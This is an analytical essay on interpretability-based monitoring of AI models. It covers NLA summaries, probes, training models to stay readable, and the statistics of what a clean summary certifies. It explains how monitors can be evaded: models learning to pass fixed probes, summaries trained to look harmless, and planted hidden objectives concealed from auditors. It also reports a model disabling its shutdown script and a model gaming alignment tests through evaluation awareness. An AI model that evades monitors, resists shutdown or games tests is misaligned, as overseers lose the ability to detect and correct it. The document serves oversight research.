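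*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports a related result for individual neurons. For 14 code constructs (building blocks of a programming language), the neurons that mattered most partway through training mattered less by the end than the neurons that were most important then. Removing the earlier neurons at the end of training did no clearly greater harm than removing random ones. Yet a linear probe on the activations could identify the construct with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three checkpoints tested.

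Collapse appeared when Dingeto tried to make the model easier to reconstruct by training it to bring each activation closer to its own reconstruction. This shrinks the reconstruction error, but it also removes whatever the reconstruction had left out. At every strength Dingeto tried, slot content that a probe could previously read disappeared, and newly trained probes failed as well. The models still predicted text as well as before. A developer watching only the reconstruction score could have mistaken this for progress, since the score improves as the content is lost.

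The old probe fails in both cases, so an overseer needs a new one to tell them apart. If the new probe succeeds, the content has drifted. If it also fails, the content has either gone from that layer or taken a form that a linear probe can't read. Dingeto concludes that it has gone, which is plausible for these small models but harder to establish for a large one.

### Training a model to stay readable

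Dingeto's remedy is to train the monitored model so that chosen content remains easy to read. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers, or heads, to one of the model's layers. Each head has to predict a known fact about the text from the activation, and its errors count towards the model's training loss:

loss = L_text + w · L_heads

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the heads' prediction error, and w is the weight on L_heads. Decodability supervision trains both the heads and the model on this combined loss, so the model comes to store the chosen facts where a linear classifier can decode them.

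The heads and the model could also adapt to each other in a way that works only for those heads, so Dingeto tested the result with probes that were not used in the training. In the story models, these probes read the chosen slots perfectly in all five runs. Newly trained NLAs described those slots correctly almost every time, without the private codes Dingeto had found in the ordinary story NLAs.

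A larger test continued the training of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. The heads were trained to predict which of 64 common words had occurred in recent text. Independent probes then detected those words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without heads. Any harm to text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

When Dingeto increased the list to 512 words, the heads could reach a low loss by always predicting "absent", because each word was usually absent. The low loss looked like success, but the independent probes showed that nothing had become readable. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this, but made text prediction worse.

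Making content readable by a probe did not ensure that an NLA would report it. On Pythia, 44% of the words that a new verbaliser named had occurred, compared with 6% for the control model. When a probe detected the same share of the words present, about 80% of its detections were correct. So the probe was the better check on the verbaliser's claims. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 in the control model. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored 0.952 on the RECAP model, while the control model's probe fell to chance.

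This protection covers only the chosen content. For words outside the list of 64, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the control. It also fades once the heads are gone. Dingeto removed them, trained the model further on ordinary text, and fitted new probes at each stage:

| Steps after removing the heads | AUROC, RECAP model | AUROC, control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
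| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 |

The probes were new each time, so this is a loss of readable content rather than drift. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved part of the benefit, and scores were 0.85 to 0.90 after 2,000 steps.

Dingeto acknowledges that the evidence comes from toy models and one small real model, mostly with a single seed, and that the method can't be added to a model whose weights are fixed. The method also certifies what an activation stores, not what the model uses, and replacing the activation at the supervised layer barely changed Pythia's behaviour. Someone also has to supply the right answers for the heads, which is easy for "which words occurred?" but much harder for "does the model intend to deceive the user?"

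### Rewarding summaries that look harmless

So far, the summaries have gone wrong as a side effect of training. If a developer rewards a model for producing harmless-looking summaries, training has a direct reason to change them. Suppose misconduct earns the model 1 extra point on its task, and a warning in the summary costs it 3 points:

| Conduct | Summary | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | No warning | 0 |
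| Misbehaves | Warning | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Misbehaves | No warning | 1 |

Misconduct that the summary doesn't report receives the highest reward. A larger penalty would not help, because it applies only when the warning appears in the summary. If training also updates the verbaliser with this reward, the verbaliser can learn to write less alarming summaries while the monitored model stays the same.

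Training need not lead to the third row. Good behaviour may be easier to learn, particularly if misconduct brings little reward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 point that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, calls training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", because it teaches a model to defeat the tools that overseers need to catch misbehaviour.

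Research has found that optimisation can hide content from monitors of a model's internals, but the outcome depends on whether the monitor is updated as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the training signal. When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to pass them and still complied with harmful requests. When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, the models' behaviour changed. The honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. In the experiments on harmful requests, the models rarely refused outright. One answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and the models often produced broken text or misread the request.

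Some researchers therefore resist a general ban on training with model internals. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Nanda writes that the technique could help safety, that its net effect is unknown, and that it is too cumbersome in current frontier training to pose an imminent risk. *Intentional design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, favours methods that shape what a model learns from each example without pushing against the training process. RECAP does not fit neatly on either side of this dispute, because it trains on internals but rewards correct answers about the text, so the model gets no reward for appearing harmless.

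### What a model cannot hide from every reader

A model can conceal only so much, because it has to represent what it acts on. If it behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, its activations must differ between the two situations at some point, or its outputs would be the same. In principle, some method of reading the activations could therefore tell the two situations apart.

That gives much less assurance about any particular summary. The difference may be at a layer the NLA doesn't read, or in a direction its verbaliser hasn't learned to describe. If the behaviour has become a habit, the activations may show what the model is about to do but contain no explicit reason for it. And a reader that exists in principle is useful only if the overseer can build it, which usually requires labelled examples of what the overseer is looking for.

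*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained a model against continuously refitted probes and found that new probes, trained from scratch afterwards, still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with 0.98 to 0.99, close to the original scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but the new probes used labelled examples from the same datasets as the training. They show that the model still distinguishes honest from dishonest text, which would be true whether training had reformed the model or left it deceptive. Similarly, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) could not determine whether training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output.

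### Refitting, retesting and holding back a check

An overseer should retest the summariser after any further training. Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tune, with lighter spot checks after quantisation. Waiting until the end of a long training run may be too late, since Dingeto's probes failed within 1,500 steps. A fall in an NLA's reconstruction score would be a useful warning, but a steady score would not show that its summaries still include rare content. A better test is to give a copy of the updated model a known secret and check whether the summary includes it.

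If the test fails, the repair that takes the least work is to map the new activations onto the old ones. The developer must have kept the old model, or its activations on a fixed set of texts. The map can restore only what the old summariser could read, so a model that has learned new concepts may need a new summariser.

The developer should also keep the summaries out of the reward. Choosing between trained versions of a model can still create a weaker form of the same pressure. If a team trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest warnings, it favours versions that behave well, but also versions whose internal states the summariser describes poorly.

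For this reason, the overseer needs at least one check that has not influenced the training or the choice of model version, such as a probe that a separate team fits to the finished model. The check stays independent only while nobody uses its results to train the model. If the developer retrains the model until the probe stops firing, the probe has influenced which version was kept, and the overseer needs another one.

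## What a summary with no warning in it tells an overseer

The conclusion an overseer can draw from a summary with no warning depends on what the overseer wants to use the summaries for, and on how often they would have contained a warning if there had been a problem. An overseer who retests the summariser after every update and keeps it out of the training signal still needs to consider both.

### Leads, alarms and certificates

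Overseers use summaries for three purposes:

- A lead suggests something to investigate.
- An alarm flags a transcript for review, or stops an action until someone has looked at it.
- A certificate supports a claim of absence, such as "this transcript contains no sabotage" or "this model has no hidden objective".

Omissions do the least harm when a summary is used only to find leads. When Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, one recurring theme in the NLA texts was a good enough lead, whatever else the texts left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that investigators generally use NLAs to generate hypotheses, then test them with other methods that may take more resources. An investigator loses some time on a wrong lead, but is no worse off than before if the summary leaves a lead out.

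An alarm that misses some cases can still be worth running if it catches enough of the others, especially when other safeguards back it up. But someone has to spend time reviewing each false alarm.

A certificate based solely on the absence of warnings in summaries is reliable only if omissions are rare, because a summary that leaves out sabotage can look just like a summary of harmless work.

Anthropic reports that NLA texts showed evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The difference is worth investigating because it suggests that the model may not treat benchmark problems like ordinary work. But the measurement covered only 50 tokens of each response, so an overseer can't conclude that the model was unaware of the test on the other 74% of problems.

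### Ten dangerous transcripts in ten thousand

Suppose a monitor reads summaries of 10,000 transcripts, and 10 of the transcripts contain dangerous content. Its recall is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 4%. On average, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (10) | 6 | 4 |
| Harmless (9,990) | 400 | 9,590 |

This monitor is useful as an alarm. Reviewers read about 406 transcripts instead of 10,000 and find six of the ten dangerous ones. Only about one in 68 flagged transcripts is dangerous, but that is still 15 times the rate in the whole set.

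It is much less useful as a certificate. The risk that remains in an unflagged transcript follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(dangerous | no flag) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of transcripts that are dangerous, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. With these numbers, the risk that a transcript is dangerous when its summary contains no warning is 4 in 9,594, or about 0.04%, down from 0.10% before anyone read the summary.

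When dangerous content is rare, the formula simplifies to

risk after a clean summary ≈ p × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

With a recall of 60%, a clean summary multiplies the risk by 0.4/0.96, or about 0.42. With a recall of 10%, it multiplies the risk by 0.94, lowering it only from 0.10% to 0.094%. If recall were no higher than the false-alarm rate, a clean summary would provide no reassurance. Recall may be even lower than 10% for some content, as it was for the causal links that Karvonen and colleagues looked for in NLA texts.

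Eliminating false alarms would help the reviewers, but the risk in an unflagged transcript would still be 0.04%. To lower that risk to 0.01%, the monitor would need a recall of about 90%, and to lower it to 0.001%, about 99%. A 0.04% risk is tolerable if the harm is rudeness, but it may not be if the harm is an attempt to disable a safeguard.

Many transcripts together can be more informative than one. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a model ever produces this content, and reviewers find that all of the roughly 400 flags are false. If there were ten dangerous transcripts and the monitor had an independent 60% chance of catching each, it would miss all ten with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The overseer could be fairly confident that the set did not contain ten such transcripts. But this reasoning fails if the monitor misses them all for the same reason.

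All these calculations also require the overseer to know the monitor's recall, which means testing it on cases where the truth is known. If the monitor catches 20 out of 20 known cases, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim of 99% recall, it would have to catch about 300 known cases without a miss.

The known cases must also resemble the unknown ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception, so its measured recall would be misleading for the cases that matter most.

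### Reading again with the same method

An overseer who doubts one clean summary could generate several more for the same transcript. Suppose the monitor reads each of the 10,000 transcripts three times and flags any that gets a warning in at least one summary. If its misses were independent, it would miss a dangerous transcript all three times with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, and the probability that an unflagged transcript is dangerous would fall to about 0.007%.

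But a recall of 60% could also mean that the method always describes the content in six of ten dangerous transcripts and never does in the other four. In that case, 300 readings of each transcript would flag the same six as three readings.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let c be the share of dangerous cases that the method always misses, and m the chance that it misses one of the others on a single reading:

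share missed after n readings = c + (1 − c) · mⁿ

If c is 30% and m is one in seven, a single reading has a recall of 60%, as before. Three readings raise it to just under 70%, and further readings can't raise it above 70%. If false alarms are independent, three readings also increase false flags from 400 to about 1,150.

Several kinds of omission have a shared cause, so they recur across summaries. An SAE with no feature for a concept will miss that concept at every token. For the Haiku 3.5 variant that exploits biases in reward models, texts from the later-layer NLAs did not mention reward models, and more texts would probably not have helped. Training a second NLA the same way would remove some chance differences but keep the omissions that the training method causes.

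An overseer can get some idea of c by reading known cases repeatedly. If later readings keep catching cases that earlier ones missed, more readings are worthwhile. If every reading misses the same cases, the overseer needs a different method.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the best available test of how much an NLA helps an investigator find a hidden objective. They repeated an exercise introduced in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which one group of researchers gives a model a hidden objective and others try to find it. The investigator was an AI agent and the target was the Haiku 3.5 variant.

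Anthropic's researchers had trained this model in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Researchers can use the other five to check whether this behaviour generalises to biases the model was not trained to act on.

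The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the published exercise. They ran it with different combinations of tools for talking to the target, searching the target's training data, and inspecting the target's activations with an SAE or an NLA. They had trained the SAE and the NLA at the same layer, on generic text that did not include the invented documents.

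Claude Opus 4.6 graded the report that ended each run. To win, a report had to establish the root cause, which was that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Listing the habits was not enough. The researchers had extended an earlier set of grading rules because it gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. They tuned the new rules until the grader agreed with their assessments of 22 reports, then kept the rules fixed for all runs.

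| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% of runs won, compared with under 3% without an NLA | No reliable gain |
| First-stage data only, including the invented documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| Data from all stages | More runs won | No reliable gain |

The most impressive result is the agent's success without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read NLA texts from across the response, and found some that described the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target. The result still matters for real audits because, as Anthropic points out, the data behind a misaligned objective may be extremely rare, or no specific data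 may be responsible.

The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models are biased. An overseer who read the feature labels would have known about some of the biases but not what they had in common.

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning this game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose own SAE did not help, explain that earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data, but not with one whose training text left out the invented documents. They worry that SAEs trained on the target's own data may serve mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating data.

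By contrast, the NLA helped the agent connect a habit to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. An overseer would therefore have learned little more from it about what else the model does.

The win rates also show how little a failed search would prove. Even with an NLA, agents without training data missed the root cause in at least 85% of runs. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective of this kind, and an agent that finds such objectives 15% of the time reports none. If the agent never reports one falsely, the probability falls only to

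(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

Ten independent failures would lower it to about 2%, but ten runs with the same tool and investigator are unlikely to fail independently.

Real audits would probably be harder in one respect, because someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The agent was told to find the root cause of the target's misalignment, and the win rates don't measure how often it would attribute a hidden objective to an ordinary model.

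### What a planted objective cannot show

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and reads its results cautiously, partly because the target learned its objective from documents that described it in plain English. The central concept therefore already had a name that the verbaliser could use. An objective that emerges from many small rewards might have no name, and might not be a single concept. Karvonen and colleagues also suggested that this kind of narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

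How well a planted behaviour stays hidden depends on how the model was trained. Anthropic built a set of test models called AuditBench by giving models secret behaviours and, in some versions, also training them not to confess when questioned. Without that extra training, models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents confessed on more than half of new prompts. The most effective version of the training brought confession rates below 2%. A tool that only questions the model would look excellent on the first set and nearly useless on the second, even though both had the same kinds of planted behaviour.

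An objective that arises on its own may be harder to find than a planted one because nobody wrote it down, or easier because the model wasn't trained to conceal it. So a win rate of 15% in this game is not an estimate of the share of such objectives that would be found, though planted objectives do let researchers compare tools under known conditions.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a similar view. It doesn't count deliberately constructed models among the settings it trusts most, because an investigation could study quirks that don't generalise. But it defends hidden-objective games as a fair test of understanding, since a researcher either finds the goal or doesn't. Without planted objectives, researchers would have mostly success stories, such as the Russian replies, and no count of the problems they had missed.

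Tests on planted objectives can also have the sampling problem. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes a separate trial on AuditBench models in which reading every token was not feasible. The trial instead used tokens with low, random and high reconstruction error. Including high-error tokens makes sense because a poor reconstruction is a sign that the text has left something out, though not that the missing content matters.

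### Covering one method's omissions with another's

Adding a different kind of monitor can catch cases that more readings by the same one would not. Four common complements have quite different gaps:

| Method | Omissions it can cover | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A known concept that the summary leaves out, at every token | Anything nobody trained it to detect |
| Transcript monitor | Statements and actions outside the tokens the summary covers | Anything the model does not write or do |
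| Causal intervention | Whether the model uses a concept, and how | Concepts nobody thought to test |
| Training-data search | Objectives with a source in the data, whatever the activations show | Objectives with no obvious source |

Probes work best when the overseer can name the concern and has labelled examples of it. They outperformed SAE-based detectors on such tasks, and they need little enough compute that they might cover a whole training run, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider infeasible for NLAs. Those researchers also mention backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when methods that examine its mechanisms can detect that trigger. However, an NLA might reveal information that a linear probe can't read because the model encodes it nonlinearly.

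A transcript can sometimes answer the question without any access to internals. DeepMind's researchers studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems in a terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. To test this, the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

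Causal interventions can also reveal when a clean test result is misleading. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a measured misbehaviour rate of 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had recognised the tests and chosen its actions accordingly. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, as in the Opus 4.6 study, the rate rose to about 8%. Even that may be too low, because the subtraction only partly corrected for the model's awareness. The original 0% was clearly not evidence that the model would behave well outside the tests. The researchers could run this intervention only because they already suspected evaluation awareness.

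How well training-data search works depends on where the investigator looks. In the hidden-objective game, agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with access to all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that misalignment begins there, but the invented documents were in the first stage. Agents limited to that stage searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the NLA was close to being a distraction for them.

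How much a second monitor adds depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches. Suppose two monitors each catch six of the ten dangerous transcripts. If they catch the same six, the pair still misses four. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 1.6 on average, and if their misses don't overlap, it misses none. A weaker monitor that catches three can add more than one that catches six, if those three are among the four the first one missed. Overseers should test monitors together on the same known cases, because separate recall figures don't show the overlap.

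The rule for combining them matters too. With independent errors, two monitors that each have a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 4% give these results:

| Flag a transcript when | Dangerous ones caught | False flags | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor warns | 8.4 of 10 | about 780 | 0.017% |
| Both monitors warn | 3.6 of 10 | about 16 | 0.064% |

When a flag requires warnings from both monitors, nearly one flag in five is real, so the flags are manageable to review. But a clean result is then weaker evidence of safety than it would be from either monitor alone. A team that tightens its rules to reduce review work may not notice this, because the flags it sees each day become more reliable.

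Researchers have little evidence so far on how often real monitors miss the same things. In the blackmail evaluation, NLA texts and transcripts each contained suspicion that the other lacked, which is encouraging. *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with NLAs* reports more mixed results from applying an NLA to the monitor itself, a model that judges whether an agent has cheated to earn reward. On some datasets, the NLA texts were a better guide than the monitor's stated verdict to whether it had noticed cheating. But the monitor's written reasoning was more useful than the NLA texts, and it usually takes less work to read.

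### What the laboratories and their critics expect

In the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities for December 2026, Lindsey describes a shift from a long-term attempt to understand models' mechanisms fully to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't verbalise and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This is partly because written reasoning may become less informative, and partly because AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

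Investigating an incident and monitoring for one require different things from a summary. Investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly where to look, so a single informative text can help them a lot. A monitor has to notice the incident in the first place, so its recall matters much more. Lindsey calls for evaluating these techniques as well as improving and deploying them, and Anthropic says it tries to corroborate NLA findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Corroborating what the texts say protects against false claims, but it can't help with a problem they never mention.

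Google DeepMind's team is more explicit about what it has stopped trying to do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the hope of fully reverse-engineering a model to prove that it contains no deception as "pretty narrow". The team now judges methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks, as in its comparison of SAEs with probes. Nanda says that interpretability is not a complete solution, but that it can help other safety work in many ways.

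Nanda's example of a useful problem for interpretability is a model that puts a serious security vulnerability into monitoring code. The model might be hostile or merely confused, and the developer needs a rigorous account of what happened and why to respond properly. In this case, interpretability only has to explain a suspicious event that someone has already found, not show that no others have occurred.

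OpenAI presents monitoring as one part of a larger case for safety. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, while Apollo will assess four claims:

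- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, because training records and adversarial tests can cover gaps that monitoring leaves. But the claim that models have not attempted subversion relies heavily on the claim that the monitors have high recall, meaning that they would have detected the reasoning behind an attempt. If recall turned out to be low, finding no attempts during internal use would be much less reassuring. thezvi also criticises OpenAI for giving the assessors less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

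Some of the strongest doubts about certifying absence come from within the field. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the slightly weaker claim that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, but doesn't rule out that time and investment could change that.

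Other critics think the pragmatic programme gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measuring success by performance on tasks will crowd out attempts to understand models. It uses NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given text, and because the verbaliser may invent the thoughts an overseer wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A commenter on DeepMind's post objects that much current safety research doesn't aim to solve misalignment. Another replies that research can greatly reduce risk without solving the whole problem.

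The critics are right that task scores can't replace an understanding of what a method leaves out. The hidden-objective game supports this point, since the most successful tool without training data still failed in most runs. The critics' objections are weaker against using summaries as leads, because an investigator can test a lead without knowing which part of the activation produced it. Better tracing would help an overseer judge a summary's claims, but it wouldn't reveal what the summary omits. A complete account of the model's mechanisms might do that, but neither the pragmatists nor their critics have one.
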